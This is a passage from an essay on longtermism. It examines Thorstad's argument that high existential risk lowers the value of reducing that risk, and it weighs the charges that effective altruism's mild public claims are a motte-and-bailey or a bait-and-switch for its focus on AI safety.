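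Some participants doubted that the distinction was useful, since many projects serve both goals. One thought that work that improves the future without making it more likely to exist was less effective than work that does both. Another called the public debate "plausibly counterproductive" and said effective altruists were repeating the communication mistakes of 2022 by promoting arguments that alienate people and have little practical importance. That is a good reason to leave the subject out of a campaign, but a funder choosing between a vaccine project and research on AI-enabled dictatorship still has to weigh the two goals.

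### Thorstad's objection from high risk

Thorstad, who doubts that longtermism applies to most decisions, also argues against Greaves and MacAskill using assumptions they could accept. Longtermists commonly believe both that existential risk this century is very high, perhaps 20 per cent, and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that the first belief undermines the second, without challenging expected value or the claim that future happy lives count.

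His simplest model, which he takes from Toby Ord, gives every century the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. With a risk of 20 per cent a century, a civilisation that escapes disaster in this one can expect five centuries in total, counting the present one. With a risk of 2 per cent, it can expect fifty. Now suppose we halve this century's risk and leave later ones alone:

Risk of 20%: 10 percentage points × 5 centuries = half a century

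Risk of 2%: 1 percentage point × 50 centuries = half a century

If humanity faces the same extinction risk r every century, and each century of human life is worth v, then surviving this century is worth v/r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r, so the cut is worth f × v, however large the risk is. A higher risk gives us more to prevent but leaves less future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century of human life, because the survivors face the same danger in the next.

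Thorstad then makes the model more favourable to longtermists. If the value of successive centuries grows in proportion to time, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, cutting this century's 20 per cent risk by a tenth is still worth only half as much as the present century. If value grows with the square of time, the cut is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century. If value does not grow but the risk falls by a tenth in every future century, the reduction is worth five-ninths as much as the present century.

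A century of human life is still a great deal, so the model doesn't show that preventing extinction is a poor use of money. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, $1 billion of AI safety work lowers existential risk by one in 100,000. With ten billion people a century and a total risk of 20 per cent:

10⁻⁵ × 5 centuries × 10¹⁰ people per century = 500,000 lives

The same sum spent on malaria nets saves 250,000 lives. AI safety research saves twice as many, whereas on Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of the future's size it saved 40 trillion times as many. If they have overestimated what the research achieves by a factor of more than two, nets are better. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5 per cent instead of their cautious 0.1 per cent, the research saves 100 times as many lives as nets. Either way, the huge number of possible future people no longer settles which is better,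 and we have to argue about the research itself.

### Whether the danger will pass

Thorstad considers the "time of perils" hypothesis the most promising way to rescue the astronomical figures. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a period when they have the technology to destroy themselves but haven't yet learned to control it. If humanity gets through it and risk then falls very low, survival now could secure an immensely long future.

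The table uses Thorstad's formula to show the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's 20 per cent risk by one-tenth.

| How long risk stays at 20% a century | If it then falls to 1% | If it then falls to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Two centuries | 1.6 | 160 |
| Five centuries | 0.9 | 82 |
| Twenty centuries | 0.13 | 3 |
| Forever | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For this defence to work, risk has to fall soon and by a lot. Thorstad thinks the evidence that it will is weak, and a defender can't just point to how dangerous things are now, since high risk today is equally compatible with risk staying high forever.

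Defenders can offer two answers. The first is that the technologies that make lock-in possible could also make civilisation safe. A single pandemic or war wouldn't wipe out settlements around many stars, and AI-enforced institutions could prevent anyone from building a doomsday weapon. This is a reason to expect risk to fall, but not strong evidence that it will, because the technology doesn't exist and the same AI is a main source of the danger.

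The other answer is that the time of perils doesn't have to be likely. Greaves and MacAskill note that the largest scenario you give any credence to tends to dominate an estimate of the future's size. Suppose you think there is only a 1 per cent chance that risk will fall to 0.01 per cent after two centuries. That possibility alone makes the one-tenth cut worth 1.6 centuries, sixteen times its value if risk never falls. And 1 per cent isn't one of the tiny probabilities that critics consider it fanatical to rely on.

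This is a good reply to the claim that reducing risk has only modest value, but it doesn't restore the largest estimates. Humanity could expect to last a billion years only if risk fell to about one in ten million a century. A 1 per cent chance of that would make the cut worth about 1,600 centuries, but a one-in-a-million chance would make it worth only 0.16 of a century. To get back to trillions, defenders must assume vast populations in space as well as lasting safety, so the case depends increasingly on scenarios that critics can reasonably consider very improbable.

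Thorstad's model also reduces the value of better futures, since an improvement can last only as long as civilisation does. If risk stays at 20 per cent, making every future century a tenth better is worth 0.4 of a century. That is four times the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, and MacAskill's formula gives the same ratio. So his comparison between surviving and flourishing could be right even if both matter much less than he believes. He says that "long-term" needn't mean trillions of years. But a longtermist who expects values to stay locked in for millions of years assumes that civilisation will last that long.

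## Whether the softer versions are a motte-and-bailey or a bait-and-switch

MacAskill defends strong longtermism in philosophy papers, but only weak longtermism in his 2022 book for general readers. Effective altruists often introduce their movement by talking about malaria nets, although its largest funder spends more on AI. Some critics suspect that the mild claims are there to shield the bold ones from criticism or to draw people toward them.

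Motte-and-bailey and bait-and-switch are separate accusations. The first is about how longtermists defend their doctrine in an argument, and the second is about how they recruit people or raise money.

### What each charge has to show

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel's 2005 paper *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* compared certain doctrines to a medieval castle. The bailey is pleasant land behind a ditch, and the motte is a dark, damp stone tower. People live in the bailey, run to the motte when attackers come, and return once the attackers give up. Shackel thought Michel Foucault argued like this about truth. Foucault made the exciting claim that truth is already a form of power, but he also defined "truth" as a system of procedures for producing statements, which makes the claim rather dull.

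Scott Alexander helped popularise the term "motte-and-bailey" through posts on his blog Slate Star Codex, such as *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014), and later defended effective altruism against a similar charge.

Shackel says that such a doctrine survives by "systematic vacillation" between the two positions. To convict longtermists of this, critics need to show that:

- the mild claim and the bold claim really are different;
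- the same person makes both, or people who say they share one doctrine do;
- they retreat to the mild claim when someone challenges the bold one;
- they go on relying on the bold claim afterwards.

Defenders of a doctrine often answer that different people hold the bold claim and the mild one. Writing on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics in 2014, Shackel agreed that remarks by different people don't make up a single fallacious argument. But a motte-and-bailey is a body of claims rather than an argument, so he thought critics could fairly accuse everyone who declares allegiance to it, since some of them advance the bold claim while others protect them by defending the mild one.

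A shop commits a bait-and-switch if it advertises a £200 television it doesn't mean to sell, then steers the customers who come for it towards a £600 one. If the £200 set is for sale and the assistant argues honestly for the more expensive one, the shop hasn't cheated anyone, even if customers find the sales talk tiresome. So critics who make this charge have to show that a recruit or donor came for one cause, that the organisation wanted them for another, and that it hid this until they had given something they couldn't easily take back.

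### Who makes the charges

Torres calls the mild definition at the start of Balwit's reply "very misleading", but blames longtermism's "leading evangelists" rather than Balwit. In the source Balwit cites for the definition, MacAskill says that if we want to do the most good, we should focus on improving the very long-run future. Torres also thinks the phrase "future people have moral worth" conflates two ideas. In one example, Joey hides a nuclear bomb that will kill a million people in 1,000 years, and Suzy creates a technology that will prevent a million happy people from being born then. Most people who agree that future people matter are thinking of Joey's victims, but a total utilitarian thinks Suzy does just as much harm.

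Freddie deBoer's *The Effective Altruism Shell Game 2.0*, from late 2023, starts with the Centre for Effective Altruism's description of its project as finding the best ways to do good and putting them into practice. "Who could argue with that?" he asks. His criticism is that everyone who sincerely tries to help people already shares that goal. When you ask for specifics, he says, you find debates about the sentience of termites and a longtermism that in practice is a fixation on an AI apocalypse. He argues that the good parts aren't unique to EA, and "that which is particular to EA isn't commendable". He calls the movement a "Trojan horse for utilitarianism". He had already criticized it before Bankman-Fried's conviction, in two articles written during the publicity for MacAskill's 2022 book, which American Dreaming's *Freddie deBoer Is Wrong About Effective Altruism* answers.

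The most detailed case for a bait-and-switch is Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023). Gleiberman, a doctoral student in development policy, spent four years reading effective altruists' online discussions without joining in, and based the paper on 4,836 documents. Gleiberman argues that the movement has one message about poverty for the public and another about AI and the far future for committed members. Words with two meanings act as a "credibility bridge" between the messages. "Impartiality", for instance, first covers people in distant countries and later people in the distant future.

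Some insiders have a related worry. *My disagreements with CEA’s approach to stewarding EA* complains that members describe effective altruism as a question, while the movement increasingly gets people to follow established paths. It cites a 2022 Twitter poll in which 70 per cent of respondents called effective altruism an ideology, though the respondents were self-selected, so the poll is weak evidence of what anyone else thinks.

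These complaints contain three different pairs of claims.

| What people hear | What critics think lies behind it | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| The far future is one key priority | The far future matters most | Motte-and-bailey |
| Effective altruists buy malaria nets | They mainly want people and money for AI safety | Bait-and-switch |
| AI could kill people alive today | The main loss would be future generations | Either |

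In 2026 Torres also compared the movement's leaders to televangelists, who preach one thing and live another. Torres wrote that MacAskill boasted on television of giving away half his income without mentioning a $10 million budget to promote his book. This is a charge of hypocrisy, and even if Torres is right about the money, it doesn't show that longtermists shift between two doctrines, because someone can hold one clear doctrine and fail to live by it.

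### The weak claim in public and the strong claim in private

MacAskill has made both claims, and they differ. His 2019 post on the definition shows that he gave the mild one the unqualified name "longtermism" partly to avoid resistance. Critics can reasonably say that someone planning a motte-and-bailey would do the same.

In a motte-and-bailey, as Shackel describes it, the easily defended position is one that nobody wants to settle for. But MacAskill thought that public acceptance of the mild claim would achieve most of what longtermists want. If he meant that, he would be fairly happy to settle for the mild claim.

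Defenders can also point out that MacAskill published the distinction, and that he and Greaves still argue for the strong view under its own name. This refutes the idea that longtermists keep the strong claim private. It doesn't by itself refute the charge of vacillation, because Foucault published his dull definition too. A better defence is that MacAskill, unlike Foucault, who used one word for two things, has used two terms since 2019, so a reader can ask which of them an argument needs.

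Until 2019 "longtermism" meant the strong claim, so a defender can still answer a criticism of the old meaning by quoting the new one. Balwit came close to doing this. Torres says that both essays had named their target as the version found in Bostrom, Ord, Greaves and MacAskill, and a milder definition doesn't answer a criticism of a stronger one. But Balwit didn't rely only on the milder definition. Later in the same reply, she openly defends the claim about unborn people that Torres thinks the definition hides. She imagines everyone on Earth discovering that they are sterile, and says it would be bad that nobody would be around to enjoy life.

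The comments under *Towards a Weaker Longtermism* show how people can unintentionally protect a bold claim from criticism. One commenter told Manheim that no key researchers held the view he was attacking and that nobody called longtermist causes astronomically more effective than others. Another answered that "a fair minority of longtermists certainly say and believe this". A third, whom Gleiberman's paper identifies as Holness-Tofts, tentatively agreed with the minority. The first comment alone would have shielded strong longtermists from a criticism that applied to them, but they spoke up for the view themselves.

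They were partly arguing about the word "astronomically". One person who rejected it took it to mean a factor of about 10³⁰, but accepted a difference of a few orders of magnitude. Holness-Tofts found a factor of 1,000 plausible. A donor would act in much the same way on any of these views. If a dollar does 1,000 times as much good in AI safety as in malaria prevention, every spare dollar should go to AI safety until that advantage has fallen a thousandfold. People who deny the enormous figure when challenged, but still allocate money as though only the far future counted, would meet all four conditions.

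There is some evidence that most of the movement's leaders don't do this. According to the same discussion, most of those surveyed at a leaders' meeting wouldn't call one of the movement's funds even 100 times as effective as another, and even the most committed longtermists typically wanted about a fifth of resources to go to near-term work. But one respondent explained that his answer depended on how near-term work helps longtermist work, so we can't tell from the percentage alone whether it reflects real concern for the present or a long-term investment.

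There is little evidence that longtermists' private views differ from what they say publicly. Torres suggests in passing that Ord's book doesn't reflect what Ord really believes, but gives no evidence. Torres also reports knowing many people in the movement who find longtermism "atrocious" and keep quiet to protect their funding. If so, some people's private views are weaker than their public ones, whereas the charge requires them to be stronger.

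### Malaria nets in the introduction and AI in the budget

Gleiberman shows that people at the centre of effective altruism cared about existential risk from the start. Ord recalls that Bostrom probably introduced him to the subject on the day they met in 2003. In 2012 MacAskill wrote that new members tend to begin with poverty or animals and "often are convinced by the arguments for existential risk mitigation". Beckstead presented himself in the media as focused on global poverty while he was writing his thesis on the far future.

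In his 2022 book, MacAskill says he tried to write the case for longtermism that would have convinced him a decade earlier, which was the year of his approving remark about existential risk. The two statements are compatible, since you can respect an argument for years before you accept it. But Gleiberman's documents show that the movement didn't discover these ideas late, as a reader of the book might think.

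There is also evidence of a deliberate bait-and-switch. In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism drew its membership as a funnel, with a large "audience" at the top and a small "core" at the bottom. According to Gleiberman, it aimed to move as many people as possible towards the core. The movement's 2017 survey had found that poverty appealed most to newcomers and that AI grew more attractive with time. Jonas Vollmer, who helped lead the fundraising group Raising for Effective Giving, said in 2018 that it prioritised long-term causes, but "it's just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities".

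Holness-Tofts gave similar reasons for supporting near-term work, saying that GiveWell's record makes a good introduction to effective altruism and that some people who join through other causes end up working on longtermist ones. On this view, the near-term projects might be good only "because they might make the long-term future go better". Holness-Tofts added that their considered view was more moderate and that they didn't try to move everyone they met into longtermist work. Another commenter said that the main reason not to focus entirely on longtermism was that this would break "implicit promises" to the outside world. The commenter was admitting that outsiders had come to expect work on other causes, but was also giving a reason to continue that work.

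The charge is weakest when applied to donors. Someone who gives $4,000 to a malaria charity pays for nets, while other people fund the AI grants. Vollmer's donors may not have known what his group cared about most, but if it passed their gifts to the poverty charities they had chosen, their money was used as they intended.

Recruits have more reason to complain, because a career is harder to redirect than a donation. But the information was available, and Gleiberman accepts that the agenda was "hidden in plain sight". 80,000 Hours has put AI and other existential risks at the top of its list of problems since 2016. Singer's 2015 introduction to the movement ends with a chapter on existential risk, though he tells readers not to mind if such discussions "lead in strange directions". Leaders have also complained publicly that people wrongly think effective altruism is only about poverty.

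The funnel doesn't prove that anyone tricked recruits either. If people who care mainly about poverty tend to leave, or donate without ever joining the core, then the core will favour AI even if nobody changes their mind. Someone who hears the case for AI safety and finds it convincing may simply have been persuaded. An early interest in existential risk also doesn't show that the concern for the poor was fake, and Beckstead's donations suggest that his was real.

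Proving a bait-and-switch would require asking people who joined to fight malaria what organisers had told them, when they learned about the movement's other priorities, and whether they felt free to ignore them. Gleiberman studied documents and chose not to interview members, expecting them to be less candid in interviews than online. The documents support a weaker accusation, that organisers knew poverty attracted people, hoped many would move on to AI, and didn't always say so at the start. A student who came for malaria nets and found the main conferences giving more time to existential risk could reasonably have wished to be told beforehand.

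### Living people in the argument and future people in the motive

A longtermist can tell a health minister that monitoring wastewater would protect the minister's own voters. If that is true, the minister can rely on it without hearing about the longtermist's concern for the far future. Similarly, a woman may campaign for seat-belt laws because her brother died in a crash. That motive doesn't make her figures on lives saved less reliable, and she doesn't have to tell anyone about her grief.

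The motive matters when it would change the advice. Refuges do little for people alive today, and a long pause in AI development could shorten their lives by years if the risk is moderate. Someone who wants those policies for the sake of future generations, but defends them only as good for living voters, is relying on an unstated claim. The charge of motte-and-bailey fits if they also deny holding that claim when challenged, and the charge of bait-and-switch fits if they ask for donations by citing only the benefits to living people.

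This charge can't apply to everyone who argues from the interests of living people, since some of them, like Nanda, don't really consider themselves longtermists. One commenter on Manheim's post showed how to combine the two motives honestly, by making clear which projects need which argument. The commenter works on AI risk and probably wouldn't have started when they did without believing that the work saved more living people than GiveWell's top charities. Longtermism mattered most to them for things like refuges, seed vaults and stores of knowledge for survivors, and they thought it justified modest sacrifices but not fanatical ones.

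### The tower of assumptions

Alexander's best-known answer to such criticism is *Effective Altruism As A Tower Of Assumptions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in 2022. The tower's foundation is the idea that you should help other people in some regular, considered way. The floors above it are giving 10 per cent of your income to the poor in developing countries, then campaigns for farm animals and, near the top, stranger ideas. DeBoer had earlier complained that he found an argument for exterminating predators within ten minutes of first looking up effective altruism. Alexander doubts that many members believe this, but says that anyone who rejects it can move down a floor and oppose factory farming, or down another and help the poor. On his account, an objection brings down the whole tower only if it defeats the foundation.

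Some people say they oppose effective altruism because they think AI risk is silly. A good answer is that even if longtermism is false, malaria still kills children and bed nets still prevent it. Likewise, someone who rejects strong longtermism can still accept the weak kind.

But this argument defends only the weaker claims. Suppose a foundation gives most of its money to AI safety because it accepts strong longtermism. If a critic refutes that view, the foundation can't keep the same budget just because the case for malaria nets has survived. It has to move the money or find another argument for keeping it there. In a reply to commenters, deBoer similarly says you can't ignore "the weirdos" when they will steer the movement.

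Alexander imagines a critic who accuses him of equivocating between a particular flawed community and altruism itself to deflect all criticism. "You caught me," he replies, and asks whether the critic gives 10 per cent of their income to the world's poorest people. That is a fair challenge to someone who cites longtermism as an excuse for giving nothing, but a critic who already gives 10 per cent to malaria charities can say yes and repeat the question about the AI budget.

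Scott Alexander replies directly to the shell-game essay in *Contra DeBoer On Movement Shell Games*, on Astral Codex Ten. To show that the basic idea isn't banal, he proposes three tests: commit a fixed share of your income or your career to charity, think hard about which charities matter most, and actually do both. He guesses that fewer than a tenth of people meet the first test and fewer than a tenth of those meet the second, which would leave under one person in a hundred. He adds that many alcoholics want to stop drinking, but only some join Alcoholics Anonymous.

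The figures are guesses, but he is surely right that everyone can share a goal while few work seriously towards it. His second test, however, is a problem for the tower. He says that under many assumptions, serious analysis favours reducing existential risk, and that anyone who hasn't felt tempted by that conclusion hasn't tried the analysis. He allows that other assumptions and methods avoid it. Still, if the habit of careful calculation on the lower floors tends to lead people to the upper ones, newcomers should be told so.

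DeBoer's essay ends by asking why people don't keep the malaria work and drop the philosophy and the label. Alexander answers that groups such as GiveWell and 80,000 Hours support each other, exchange staff and meet at the same conferences, so people would need some name for them. He admits it's awkward for one name to cover both a philosophy and a social circle, but offers no solution. Those ties also let GiveWell's reputation help recruit people for AI safety, which is how Gleiberman thinks the credibility bridge works.

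### When the weaker claim is true

A defender can also reply that the mild claim is true regardless of who makes it or what else they believe. Chappell (2023) argues in *Why Not Effective Altruism?* that the movement's core ideas are excellent and widely neglected, and that reasonable people can accept them while disagreeing about how to put them into practice. Applied to longtermism, this means that a government that spends almost nothing on preventing the worst pandemics should spend more, even if the official who proposes it privately hopes humanity will settle the galaxy.

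Critics shouldn't reject a sound case for vaccines because they dislike the views associated with it. But Shackel's criticism doesn't require the mild claim, the motte, to be false. The motte is useful because it is easy to defend, and he warns against treating arguments for it as arguments for the bold claim, the bailey. That future people matter may be a good reason to prepare for pandemics, but it takes several more premises to conclude that a particular $10 million should go to AI safety rather than malaria nets.

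Strong longtermism might be true even if some of its supporters argue evasively, so a critic who shows that they do still has to answer Greaves and MacAskill's paper. Shackel wrote that diagnosing a motte-and-bailey is "invariably fatal" to a doctrine, but he had in mind doctrines whose bold claims he thought he could refute.

### What a defender would have to disclose

To escape the charges, longtermists need to say which claim a decision depends on when somebody else is about to act on it, but they don't need to begin every conversation by talking about a quadrillion future people.

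A foundation could sort its grants by asking which ones it would still fund if it gave up strong longtermism, and which it would still fund if it counted only people alive today. Suppose it spends $100 million a year and finds that it would still fund $50 million of grants after both changes, while $30 million depends on giving future people some weight and $20 million depends on strong longtermism. If it published those figures, critics of strong longtermism would know that they objected to $20 million of the grants, and the foundation couldn't defend that part by pointing to the rest. The sorting would involve a lot of judgement, since much of it depends on guesses about AI, but funders already make those guesses when they choose grants.

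A student organiser could tell newcomers how the movement's largest funder divides its money, that many organisers hope newcomers will consider working on AI, and that they are welcome to spend their whole careers on malaria. A philosopher who defends the weak claim in public could also say what they think of the strong one, even if they are unsure. MacAskill disclosed Greaves's doubts about the strong claim, but only in a forum comment, which few readers of their paper would have seen.

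A drawback of such candour is that some students who came because of the malaria nets would leave before anyone could try to persuade them about AI.
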